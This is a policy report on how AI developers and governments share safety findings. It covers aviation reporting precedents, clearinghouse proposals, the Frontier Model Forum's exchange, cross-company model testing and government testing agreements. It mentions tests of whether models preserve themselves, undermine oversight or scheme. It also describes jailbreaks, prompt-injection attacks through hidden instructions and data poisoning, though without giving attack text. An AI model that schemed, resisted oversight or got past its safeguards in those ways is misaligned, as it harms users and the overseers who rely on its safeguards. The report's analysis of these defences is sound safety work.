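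The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA, an association of American pilots and aircraft owners, the programme received no reports in its first six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that such a system could not work if the FAA received the information. Pilots who reported their mistakes would be admitting them to the agency that could suspend their licences. The union proposed NASA instead, which understood aviation and had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

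Pilots who report have two legal protections. Under the regulation quoted by NASA (2016), the FAA will not use a report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it still waives the penalty, provided the violation was inadvertent and meets certain other conditions. One condition, noted in FAA Safety Briefing (2010), is that the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The programme does not cover accidents or criminal offences.

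Each report reaches NASA with the sender's contact details, so analysts can telephone to clear up a point before they remove anything that could identify a person or company. If the report describes a fixable hazard, such as a confusing runway marking, NASA alerts whoever is responsible. It also publishes a newsletter, carries out research and, according to NASA's *program briefing*, keeps a database that the public can search. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, according to the federal notice described in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA says it has never revealed a sender's identity.

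The contrast between the FAA's 1975 programme and the NASA-run programme that replaced it in 1976 is the best available evidence that it matters who receives the reports. The pilots and hazards were the same, but the first programme received no reports and the second has lasted for half a century. However, an FAA official also insisted on strong immunity for the new system, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the change of recipient and how much from the immunity.

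The number of lives ASRS has saved is also hard to estimate. Reports are voluntary, so a rise in their number may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. The reports work well for identifying hazards but are a poor measure of how common those hazards are.

A second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), deals with that weakness by collecting data continuously. The FAA and the airlines started it in 2007. Airlines send data from flight recorders and employees' safety reports to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE removes identifying details and looks for patterns across the industry, such as an airport where many crews descend too steeply. An airline can compare its own record with the pooled figures but cannot look up a named competitor. The parties have agreed that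 the FAA will not use the data to punish anyone. The programme covers nearly all US airline flights.

ASIAS explains little of the 83 per cent fall in the risk of dying on a US airline flight between 1998 and 2008, though its supporters often cite that figure. It existed for only the last year or so of the period, and better cockpit warnings and training had already reduced the risk a great deal. The figure refers to the work of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, the joint government and industry body that acts on ASIAS data.

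ASIAS is the closer precedent for AI companies because its members are competing firms that pool sensitive data about their own operations. ASRS mostly protects individuals, so it would be a better model for protecting a contractor who thinks an AI company has played down her red-teaming results and wants to tell someone without losing her job.

### Two designs for an AI clearinghouse

No earlier clearinghouse handled AI capabilities, so the evidence here consists of proposals. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) is the most detailed and draws on conversations with 66 experts from government, industry and research. Dual-use capabilities can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes. The proposal borrows from the way security researchers disclose software flaws and divides the work between finders, a coordinator and defenders.

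A report would pass through these steps:

1. A finder discovers evidence of a dangerous capability. The finder may be the developer, a contractor, an outside researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder sends the coordinator a standard form. It names the model, lists the evaluations and their results, describes the safeguards and says how sensitive the information is. It leaves out the model's architecture and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing system.
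3. The coordinator's staff check that the report is in the right category and decide how urgent it is. The authors wanted a scale like the one CISA uses for software flaws, whose labels include "Track", "Attend" and "Act".
4. The coordinator sends the report to a working group of defenders. The Department of Health and Human Services would probably lead the group for biological weapons, with help from the departments of Homeland Security, State, Commerce and Defense.
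5. The defenders test the claim and respond. If hundreds of people or more could die, the matter goes to the President and the National Security Council.

The authors estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or roughly $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Although $8 million is modest by federal standards, it is four-fifths of CAISI's entire 2026 budget, which the Associated Press put at $10 million.

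One of the paper's two invented scenarios closely resembled a real case. In the scenario, outside researchers testing a biological design tool find that it can produce dangerous proteins so unlike known ones that DNA companies' screening software would miss them. The coordinator alerts the biological working group, a military laboratory checks the finding, and agencies work with DNA companies to improve screening. By the time the paper appeared in June 2024, Horvitz and Wittmann had already found much the same flaw, in October 2023, and were handling it in confidence through people they knew. They managed without a clearinghouse, but they had the contacts and standing of a large company. A graduate student who found the flaw might not have known whom to call, which is the paper's best argument for a central office.

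O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to require the most advanced developers to report, with penalties for false or missing reports. This would turn sharing into reporting, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned that companies will say less where a remark can trigger a legal duty. To address this problem, they proposed exempting trade secrets from public-records requests and shielding companies from regulatory liability for the results they reported. They also described a voluntary version based on written agreements, in case Congress did not act.

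Some of the experts also worried that a system that reacts to sudden jumps in ability could miss a danger that builds up through many small improvements, none of which looks worth reporting. Many of the people interviewed found the definition of a dangerous capability too vague. A nervous company might then report everything, leaving the office with more reports than it could handle, while a less nervous one might decide that its finding did not qualify.

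*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the other main proposal, would have developers send information directly to government bodies, other participating developers, and independent experts in universities and non-profits. No central office would sort the reports. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the co-authors were employed, so the design reflects some knowledge of what a developer might accept.

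Details of how a company builds and trains a model go only to the government, while information about risks, harms and safeguards goes to all three groups. Developers receive information only if they contribute some, which discourages free-riding. Companies could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith.

The two papers disagree about whether reports should cover training methods. Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to receive descriptions of a model's architecture and training techniques, because officials can't judge a technology they don't understand. O'Brien and colleagues thought reports should omit these details. Their caution seems right for a forum that deals with dangerous capabilities. An official can respond to a model that helps with pathogen work without knowing how the company built it, and a government file holding several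 companies' training methods would be a valuable target for spies.

In Kolt and colleagues' list of biosecurity information, a company's training data on biology would go only to the government, but evidence that its model can explain how to obtain or make a pandemic pathogen would also go to competitors and outside experts. The scheme sorts information mainly by how much a competitor would gain from it, while the Frontier Model Forum's later tiers sort it mainly by how much an attacker would gain. The second approach is safer for biological findings, although Kolt and colleagues did require recipients to have strong security and suggested that a developer might show dangerous capabilities to only some government agencies.

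They also proposed removing companies' names from the reports that competitors and experts see, while letting trusted government bodies know who sent them. They admitted that readers might identify the company from the tests described. If the details fit *k* companies equally well, a guess has a 1/*k* chance of being right. For an anonymous report from one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, that chance starts at 1/6, or about 17 per cent, and a clue that fits only two of them raises it to 50 per cent. Pilots who report anonymously are harder to identify because there are far more of them.

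Governments and companies have since put parts of these ideas into practice, usually without adopting either design as a whole. Both papers built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers report some test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California passed a law protecting whistleblowers at large AI developers, as O'Brien and colleagues had wanted at the federal level. The large companies' own sharing agreement resembles the voluntary route in Kolt and colleagues' paper, but doesn't guarantee independent experts a seat. The US government took up the idea of an AI-ISAC in July 2025 and the idea of a clearinghouse in 2026, though the similar wording doesn't prove that officials got either idea from these papers.

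### A new body or the existing centres

IT-ISAC, one of the existing ISACs, objected to the AI-ISAC, arguing that AI is one of many tools attackers use. Nobody has set up a separate centre for phishing (tricking people with fake messages), because a company needs to see all its threats together to decide which to deal with first. An AI-assisted attack would also affect a hospital and a power station differently, and each already has a centre that knows its industry. IT-ISAC said its members regularly discussed AI threats and had dedicated forums for them.

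IT-ISAC's most persuasive point was that government officials with intelligence about AI threats can already give it to the existing centres. If intelligence officers don't want to release a warning, a new organisation won't change their minds. The history of AIS also supports IT-ISAC's case. The exchange was free and had a legal mandate but still lost two-thirds of its participants, so a new body can't assume that anyone will take part. The argument isn't wrong just because IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in the outcome, since a new centre could take some of its work and members.

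The argument, however, depends on treating AI as something attackers use. In the capability finding, a company has discovered what its own product can do before anybody has misused it, and the people who most need to know are virologists and officials who have no reason to belong to an information technology centre. O'Brien and colleagues objected to an AI-ISAC for a different reason. They feared that a centre covering every AI risk would receive so many reports that the few dangerous ones would be delayed. They also preferred a government office, because ISACs are usually private and these findings call for very high security.

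The dispute over whether to use existing centres or create a new body is easier to resolve if each handles a different kind of information. The existing centres are well placed to warn their members when criminals start using the shared jailbreak to write malware. The case for a new body is stronger for findings about what models can do. That body could start small, with a few developers, government testers and biologists with security clearances.

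### The capability finding in each form

Suppose a company wants to do the right thing after a trial suggests that its unreleased model greatly helps with one step of pathogen work. The release is six weeks away.

If it uses a government exchange like AIS, the report will arrive almost immediately. But the fixed format will probably reduce it to the model's name, the area of biology and a score, without the details needed to interpret the score, such as how much biology the volunteers knew and whether beginners usually fail at that step. The exchange will then copy the result to every participant, though most of them could do nothing useful with it. With 105 recipients, and the same invented 1 per cent chance that each one leaks, the chance of at least one leak is about 65 per cent.

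An ISAC would have people to read the report, and one run by AI developers would understand the trial. But its members would include the company's competitors, who would learn that a strong biology model was coming and roughly what it could do. The company's lawyers might therefore spend most of the six weeks deciding whether to send anything. Removing the company's name would hardly help, because so few companies could have sent the report. Unless the centre had biologists and a firm arrangement with the government, the finding could circulate in the industry without reaching anyone who could judge how dangerous it was.

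The company could be frank with an independent third party without handing the result to a regulator. But removing identities is harder for AI results than for aviation reports. NASA can delete a pilot's name from a report of a confusing runway marking and lose nothing, because the marking is dangerous whichever pilot reports it. A dangerous capability belongs to a particular model. Naming the model identifies the company, but without the name officials can't tell which release to worry about. A third party could still usefully pool results over time. It might tell members that three of six developers had seen the same kind of uplift that year, which would show biologists where to concentrate, though too late for this release.

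A clearinghouse would keep the model's name and the details of the trial in the report, and would send it to only a handful of people. It is the best fit for this case. It would be slow if it insisted on proof, because laboratory work to confirm a biological finding can easily take more than six weeks. The coordinator would need the power to request a delay, or extra safeguards at launch, based on a virologist's reading of the evidence. The clearinghouse might also overlook other developers. If a competitor's model has the same ability and is already on sale, the officials who receive the report have to tell that company to run the test without revealing who prompted the request. Over time, the clearinghouse would build up a record of the most dangerous thing every leading model can do, and a single breach could expose all of it, while a breach of an ISAC's mailing list might expose only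 a few warnings.

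## How AI companies share findings with one another

In March 2025, when no clearinghouse for AI capabilities existed, the largest American developers agreed to share findings directly with each other. Their agreement is the closest thing to a sharing forum that the industry has set up, but outsiders know far more about what it covers than about how the companies use it.

### The agreement of March 2025

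On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced that all its member firms had signed an information-sharing agreement. The six members were the founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus Amazon and Meta, which had joined in May 2024. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the FMF had spent about a year working with the firms' experts and lawyers to settle what to cover and how to protect the signatories legally. It had also helped to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat intelligence reports. Those are the only two named examples of information passing through the FMF, and both involved material that the companies were publishing anyway.

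The agreement covers three categories of information:

- *Vulnerabilities*, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data).
- *Threats*, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Examples include the identity of a likely attacker and technical signs of an attack.
- *Capabilities of concern*, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

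The shared jailbreak belongs in the first category and the capability finding in the third. The second category is narrower than it sounds, because it concerns threats to the models themselves. A terrorist who opens an ordinary account and asks a chatbot about pathogens is mainly a threat to other people, so it is unclear whether a warning about him would count.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) later published a list of nine things a recipient may do with shared information, all for safety or security. A company that receives a jailbreak may look for the same weakness in its own systems, strengthen its filters, design better tests or generate training examples that teach its model to refuse. The list does not include warning a company outside the FMF or telling a government, and the FMF restricted sharing to member firms "at this stage".

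Sharing is voluntary, and no published rule requires a member to tell the others anything, although the limits on use presumably bind a company once it has received a finding. The FMF has not published the agreement itself, so outsiders don't know which employees may see a shared finding, how long a company may keep it, or what happens to a member that misuses it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear. The list of permitted uses published in May 2026 clarified some of these details, but how members use the agreement in practice is still unclear.

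### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) first reported results on 16 February 2026, almost eleven months after the announcement. Its *Progress Update* states that members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds covered. It mentions security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories", presumably collections of prompts that get past safeguards. The FMF had also used the exchange to write guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts, and to build datasets for testing them.

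None of the items it mentions is a capability finding. Only one general sentence supports the claim that members have told each other about dangerous abilities in their models.

Later statements add little to the February update. In May the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June that the FMF had successfully established the exchange, and referred the subcommittee to the February update for details (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Nobody has said how many items were shared, named a jailbreak that a warning helped to block, or identified a company that changed a model because of something it learned. The FMF promised in May to publish more over the coming months, but its *Publications* list, which runs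 to the summer of 2026, shows no later report on the exchange.

The agreement's existence, signatories and scope are well documented, but the claim that it has made models safer comes only from the organisation that runs it. The claim may still be true. Members lose little by sharing jailbreaks, and the mention of repositories is fairly specific, so it would be surprising if they had shared nothing. But there is no comparable reason to believe that a company has told its competitors about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model.

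The FMF has no equivalent of the inspector general who counts what goes through Automated Indicator Sharing. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) asked for public information on how much members use the exchange. Both have reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of them. Their request seems easy to grant, because the number of jailbreaks shared in a year doesn't reveal how any of them work. But a count alone would reward volume, so the time each recipient took to block a shared jailbreak would be a better measure.

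### Sharing against distillation

The best outside evidence that companies share information through the exchange concerns the copying of models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models. It becomes adversarial when somebody distills another company's model on an industrial scale and against that company's terms of service. The copier opens accounts, sends huge numbers of prompts, and uses the answers as training data. Meserole warned that the student acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, so the danger grows if the copier releases the student for anyone to download.

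People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). This could help because a copier who divides requests among the three companies may look like an ordinary heavy customer to each of them, and they can see the pattern only if they share information.

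This account comes from journalists rather than the FMF, but its anonymous sources may well have worked for the companies. The report also named only three of the six members.

Warnings about distillation are also unusually easy to share, because the companies face a common attacker, as the banks in the Financial Services ISAC do. Findings about dangerous capabilities don't have that advantage, so success against distillation is weak evidence that the exchange would work for them. Even with distillation, the companies are unsure what they can legally share. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competition and export-control law allows, and added that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

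### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Each company switched off some of the outer filters on its own models so that the other's testers could see how the models themselves behaved. The companies published their results at the end of August.

Anthropic tested whether four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, flattered users, helped with misuse, tried to preserve themselves or undermined oversight. It found that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including requests about biological weapons. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put the developer's instructions ahead of a user's, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed. The Claude models were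 good at putting the developer's instructions first but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They often declined to answer when unsure of a fact, in up to 70 per cent of cases on some tests, whereas OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Unlike the FMF's reports, this exercise described specific weaknesses that a rival had found in named models. It also showed that a company will publish a result in which a competitor does better. But it was a single exercise on models that were already on sale, and each company used tests built with its own models in mind, which could distort the comparison in either direction. The tests mostly measured what the models would do and did not measure uplift, so they would not have produced the capability finding.

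The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had later discussed formalizing the arrangement. Under the proposed terms, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), each would access the other's commercial models through the ordinary software interface and promise to keep none of the data. A summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, adds that the terms excluded unreleased models and that the discussions had taken place earlier in the year.

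Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai described the negotiations as ongoing, but two days later *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had quietly dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. Ehsan's version fits better with the original headline, which put the deal in the past.

The risk of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, helps explain the promise to keep no data. Safety testing and distillation both involve sending a model large numbers of prompts and collecting its answers, so a competitor that tests a model thoroughly could use the answers to train a rival product unless it deletes them. But a tester that deletes everything may struggle to prove a finding that the other company disputes.

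### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shares access to a model instead of reports about one. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic did not offer it to the public. Selected organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. The first partners included Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and expected the partners to share lessons with each other where they could.

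Most of what Glasswing partners learn is about flaws in ordinary software, and it goes to whoever can write the patch. This makes Glasswing more a defence programme than a forum on AI risk. It also led to some work on the models' own weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it had been developing with its partners.

Glasswing still shows that a company will let competitors see a dangerous capability for themselves. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three of the FMF's other members, had access to Mythos and could judge the capability better by using the model than by reading about it. The approach would be harder to copy in biology, where a few months' head start is rarely enough to prepare a defence. Anthropic also decides who gets access, so an organisation it overlooks has no forum to appeal to.

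### Who is outside

SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, though SpaceXAI builds some of the most capable models in the world and Nvidia releases models of its own. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on the expansion in May, and it has not announced that any outside company has joined.

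Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), were also planning a separate safety standards organisation without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that its model was FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine and expel its members. If the new body had similar powers, it could in principle require companies to share findings. There is no public evidence that the FMF can do this.

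Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly outside too, including Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot. They could use the help, because the security company Gray Swan found open-weight models generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In one test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to process. Given up to 15 attacks, they compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and an open Nvidia model 94.3 per cent of the time.

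Admitting the Chinese companies would be awkward, because members use the exchange to catch Chinese competitors copying their models. A company that received this information would learn how the others detect copying. The FMF could share only jailbreak warnings with a wider group, but it has not announced any such plan.

Developers of biological AI models are also left out of the exchange. Their absence matters more for sharing findings about capabilities of concern than for sharing jailbreaks. Some of the most worrying capability findings may come from their models, while a model that outputs protein sequences often has no refusals to bypass.

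Businesses that only deploy other companies' models are outside as well, but they have one public source of test results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for each model but keeps the test questions private, so a hospital can compare chatbots without learning how to attack them. Its test of safeguards against biological misuse covers 54 models. The safeguards on Gemini 4 Neon, one of Google's newest models, failed within a single attempt 6.2 per cent of the time. A hospital can use such scores to choose a model, but not to learn about newly discovered jailbreaks.

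### The shared jailbreak

Suppose the tester who finds the shared jailbreak works for an FMF member. Two of the three rival chatbots belong to other members, and the third belongs to a company that is not a member.

Her employer may hesitate to share the finding, because she probed three competitors' chatbots for harmful answers, which developers' usage policies usually prohibit. If the employer shares it anyway, the two members can confirm that the prompt works and adjust their filters, perhaps within days. The agreement was designed for this kind of case and probably handles it well.

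The result is less certain if an independent researcher finds the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For biology jailbreaks, both companies required the researcher to be accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement that did not clearly allow her to warn a second company. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly lets researchers tell other affected developers, but it does not cover biology prompts. The company that receives the report could pass the prompt to the other FMF members itself, but it is not publicly known whether companies do this with reports from outsiders.

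| Affected party | Would it hear through the FMF? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The two rival members | Yes, if the finder's employer chooses to share | Block the prompt for every user |
| The rival outside the FMF | No | Block the prompt, if somebody warns it privately |
| Developers of open-weight models, including Chinese ones | No | Train the next version to refuse, but not repair copies already downloaded |
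| A business running a downloaded model | No | Add its own filter or change models |
| A business using a member's model over the internet | No | Nothing, since the member's repair protects it automatically |

Developers may not respond to private warnings. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. In July 2026, researchers at six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the centre that has coordinated repairs to ordinary software since 1988. The tool could extend reporting to developers outside the FMF, but only if they choose to respond.

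A company that hears about a jailbreak may still fail to fix it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research with a similar split and note that the attacks combined simple techniques that were already public. The developers of the weak models could have known about these techniques without belonging to any forum, but they had not defended against them well enough.

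Parties who miss the warning also limit its benefit to everyone else, because an attacker who can reach every model will use whichever vulnerable one gives the most help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the members' jailbroken models would score 10 for help with a particular attack and the best model outside the group would score 7. Blocking the prompt on all the members' models would then reduce the help available from 10 to 7. If the outside model catches up to 10, the members' repairs achieve almost nothing against an attacker who is willing to switch.

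The new scales for rating jailbreaks use the same comparison. Anthropic's draft gives a jailbreak the lowest rating if it offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools. The FMF released its own draft in November 2026, with comments open until 21 December, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a similar moving baseline. This is a sensible way to decide which repairs are most urgent, but it also means that a careless developer outside the FMF can lower the severity rating of a member's jailbreak by releasing an equally capable model with poor safeguards. Both drafts cover only cyberattacks, so the members who received the biology prompt would have no agreed scale to decide how quickly to act.

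## How AI companies share findings with governments

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange connects companies only with each other, so a developer that wants officials to know about a model's dangerous ability has to tell them separately. For biological abilities, the main way to do this is a testing agreement with CAISI or UK AISI.

### Testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in August 2024. They agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in return. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI,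 dated 5 May 2026, brought the number of developers to five.

Developers may give models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes. Testers can then measure dangerous abilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

The texts of the agreements are not public, so outsiders don't know whether a company must hand over its own test results, how long before release CAISI gets a model, or whether CAISI may warn one developer about something it found in another's model. The announcement of the May agreements also disappeared from the government's website, and officials had not explained why when Reuters reported it (ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

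UK AISI also depends on the companies' cooperation, since it has no legal power to demand a model. It tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, models that did not refuse requests, its internal rules on what to block, and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its software, rules and filters in response.

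Anthropic gave both institutes similar access to the filters that guard Claude against biological misuse. The testers found a jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the filters instead of just blocking it. Both accounts come from the companies, but they identify the products, weaknesses and repairs, so they are much better evidence of a working exchange than the Frontier Model Forum's general statements. As far as anyone has reported, each repair helped only the company whose model the institutes had tested.

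The two institutes have also worked together. In a memorandum signed in April 2024, they agreed to develop common tests, exchange staff and information, and run at least one joint exercise. That autumn they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

The American team gave the model practical research tasks in biology and compared its answers with those of human experts. Claude did worse than the experts on most tasks, but better at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. It improved when the testers connected it to specialist biology software. The team also found that publicly known jailbreaks bypassed the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published the results on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

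The public could expect to learn roughly this much about a mild version of the capability finding. The report gave the general area of strength, the comparison with experts and the effect of the software. However, the test did not measure uplift, which an official would most need to know.

UK AISI has since used pooled reporting to publish results that would be awkward to release one model at a time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combined tests of more than 30 models and left out most of their names. In one comparison, experts took about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across biological misuse questions in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. This shows that safeguards can improve quickly, but readers can't tell which model had the weaker ones.

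CAISI had weakened by late 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, had left after three months. The head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over temporarily. In October, the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The news aggregator Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its regular assessments of models. It may still be testing them in private.

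CAISI has continued to publish guidance, including a draft on how to measure uplift, released on 24 November. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that President Trump ordered agencies to use for AI.) CAISI can also hire specialists. It has a basic ordering agreement with Signature Science, a contractor that runs laboratory trials of how much a model helps a novice. The agreement sets the terms for future orders but does not show that CAISI has placed any.

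### A classifier built from secret knowledge

In these tests the company holds sensitive information that officials want to see, whereas with the government warning, the government holds the sensitive information. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, have shown one way to handle the second situation.

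Much of what the NNSA knows about building nuclear weapons is classified, so most of Anthropic's engineers can't see it. The two organisations solved the problem in stages:

1. From April 2024, NNSA specialists red-teamed Claude in a classified setting and learned what a worrying conversation with it looked like.
2. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate such a conversation from a harmless one, for instance about nuclear power or medical treatment. The list was controlled but not classified, so ordinary engineers could work with it.
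3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless, and tried it on hundreds of invented examples.
4. The company then ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the invented questions about weapons without flagging any of the harmless ones. It raised false alarms in real use, however, some of them when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second check that looked at related conversations together helped to correct these.

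The false alarms are not surprising. If a test produces no errors in *n* harmless examples, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If 100 of the invented examples were harmless, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, or 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Real users also ask about things that the invented examples do not cover.

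Anthropic received a set of warning signs without the weapons knowledge that explained them. Officials could handle the government warning the same way, by telling developers which biology tasks to block without revealing who was attempting them or how officials knew.

Biology would be harder, though. Governments have kept the design of nuclear weapons secret since the 1940s, and few people have an innocent reason to ask about the details. Knowledge of pathogens is spread across universities, hospitals and companies, so no agency could draw up the list alone, and many people asking about them would be doing legitimate research. The list would also be an attention hazard, because it would point readers to dangerous information. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, but another developer would still need its own arrangement with the NNSA to build the same thing.

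### Cyber channels before the June order

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has worked with companies for longer than either testing institute. In January 2025 it released a playbook for sharing information about AI security through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which it plans cyber defence with companies and foreign partners. The playbook covers incidents and vulnerabilities affecting AI systems, the protections for companies that share information, and what CISA does with the reports it receives.

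Participation is voluntary. A developer might use the playbook to report that hackers got into its systems, and perhaps to report the shared jailbreak, which is a weakness in a product. The capability finding doesn't fit the playbook, because nobody has attacked anything and the model is working as designed.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a more permanent forum, an AI-ISAC run by the Department of Homeland Security and set up with help from CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, and warned that layoffs at CISA could make a new centre hard to manage.

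Seven months later, the centre still existed only as a draft memo. Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at the agency, told reporters in February 2026 that officials were considering several options and had no timetable, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He wanted to get the design right so that companies wouldn't feel they needed a parallel group. By then, the large developers' own sharing agreement was almost a year old. It is unclear whether the AI-ISAC has progressed since.

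The proposed ISAC might handle information on, for example, AI-written phishing, malware that acts on its own, and vulnerabilities in AI models. It could therefore pass details of the shared jailbreak to organisations well beyond the Frontier Model Forum's members. The plan gave CAISI, not the ISAC, the job of testing whether models could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

### The June 2026 executive order

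On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created two new channels at once. One lets officials examine a model before its release, and the other is a clearinghouse for flaws in software. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the review as follows:

1. National security agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, along with a threshold.
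2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model crosses the threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
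4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30-day period ends with the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Officials must protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property while they have access. The order directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials can decide how much to explain. It also states that the section does not authorise compulsory licensing.

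The first step is a problem for biology because the tests measure cyber capabilities. A model could give excellent help with a pandemic pathogen and still fall below the threshold. A biological model that generates protein sequences but cannot write computer code would never reach it. Officials with access to a covered model could presumably run biology tests on it if the developer agreed, but the order doesn't call for this.

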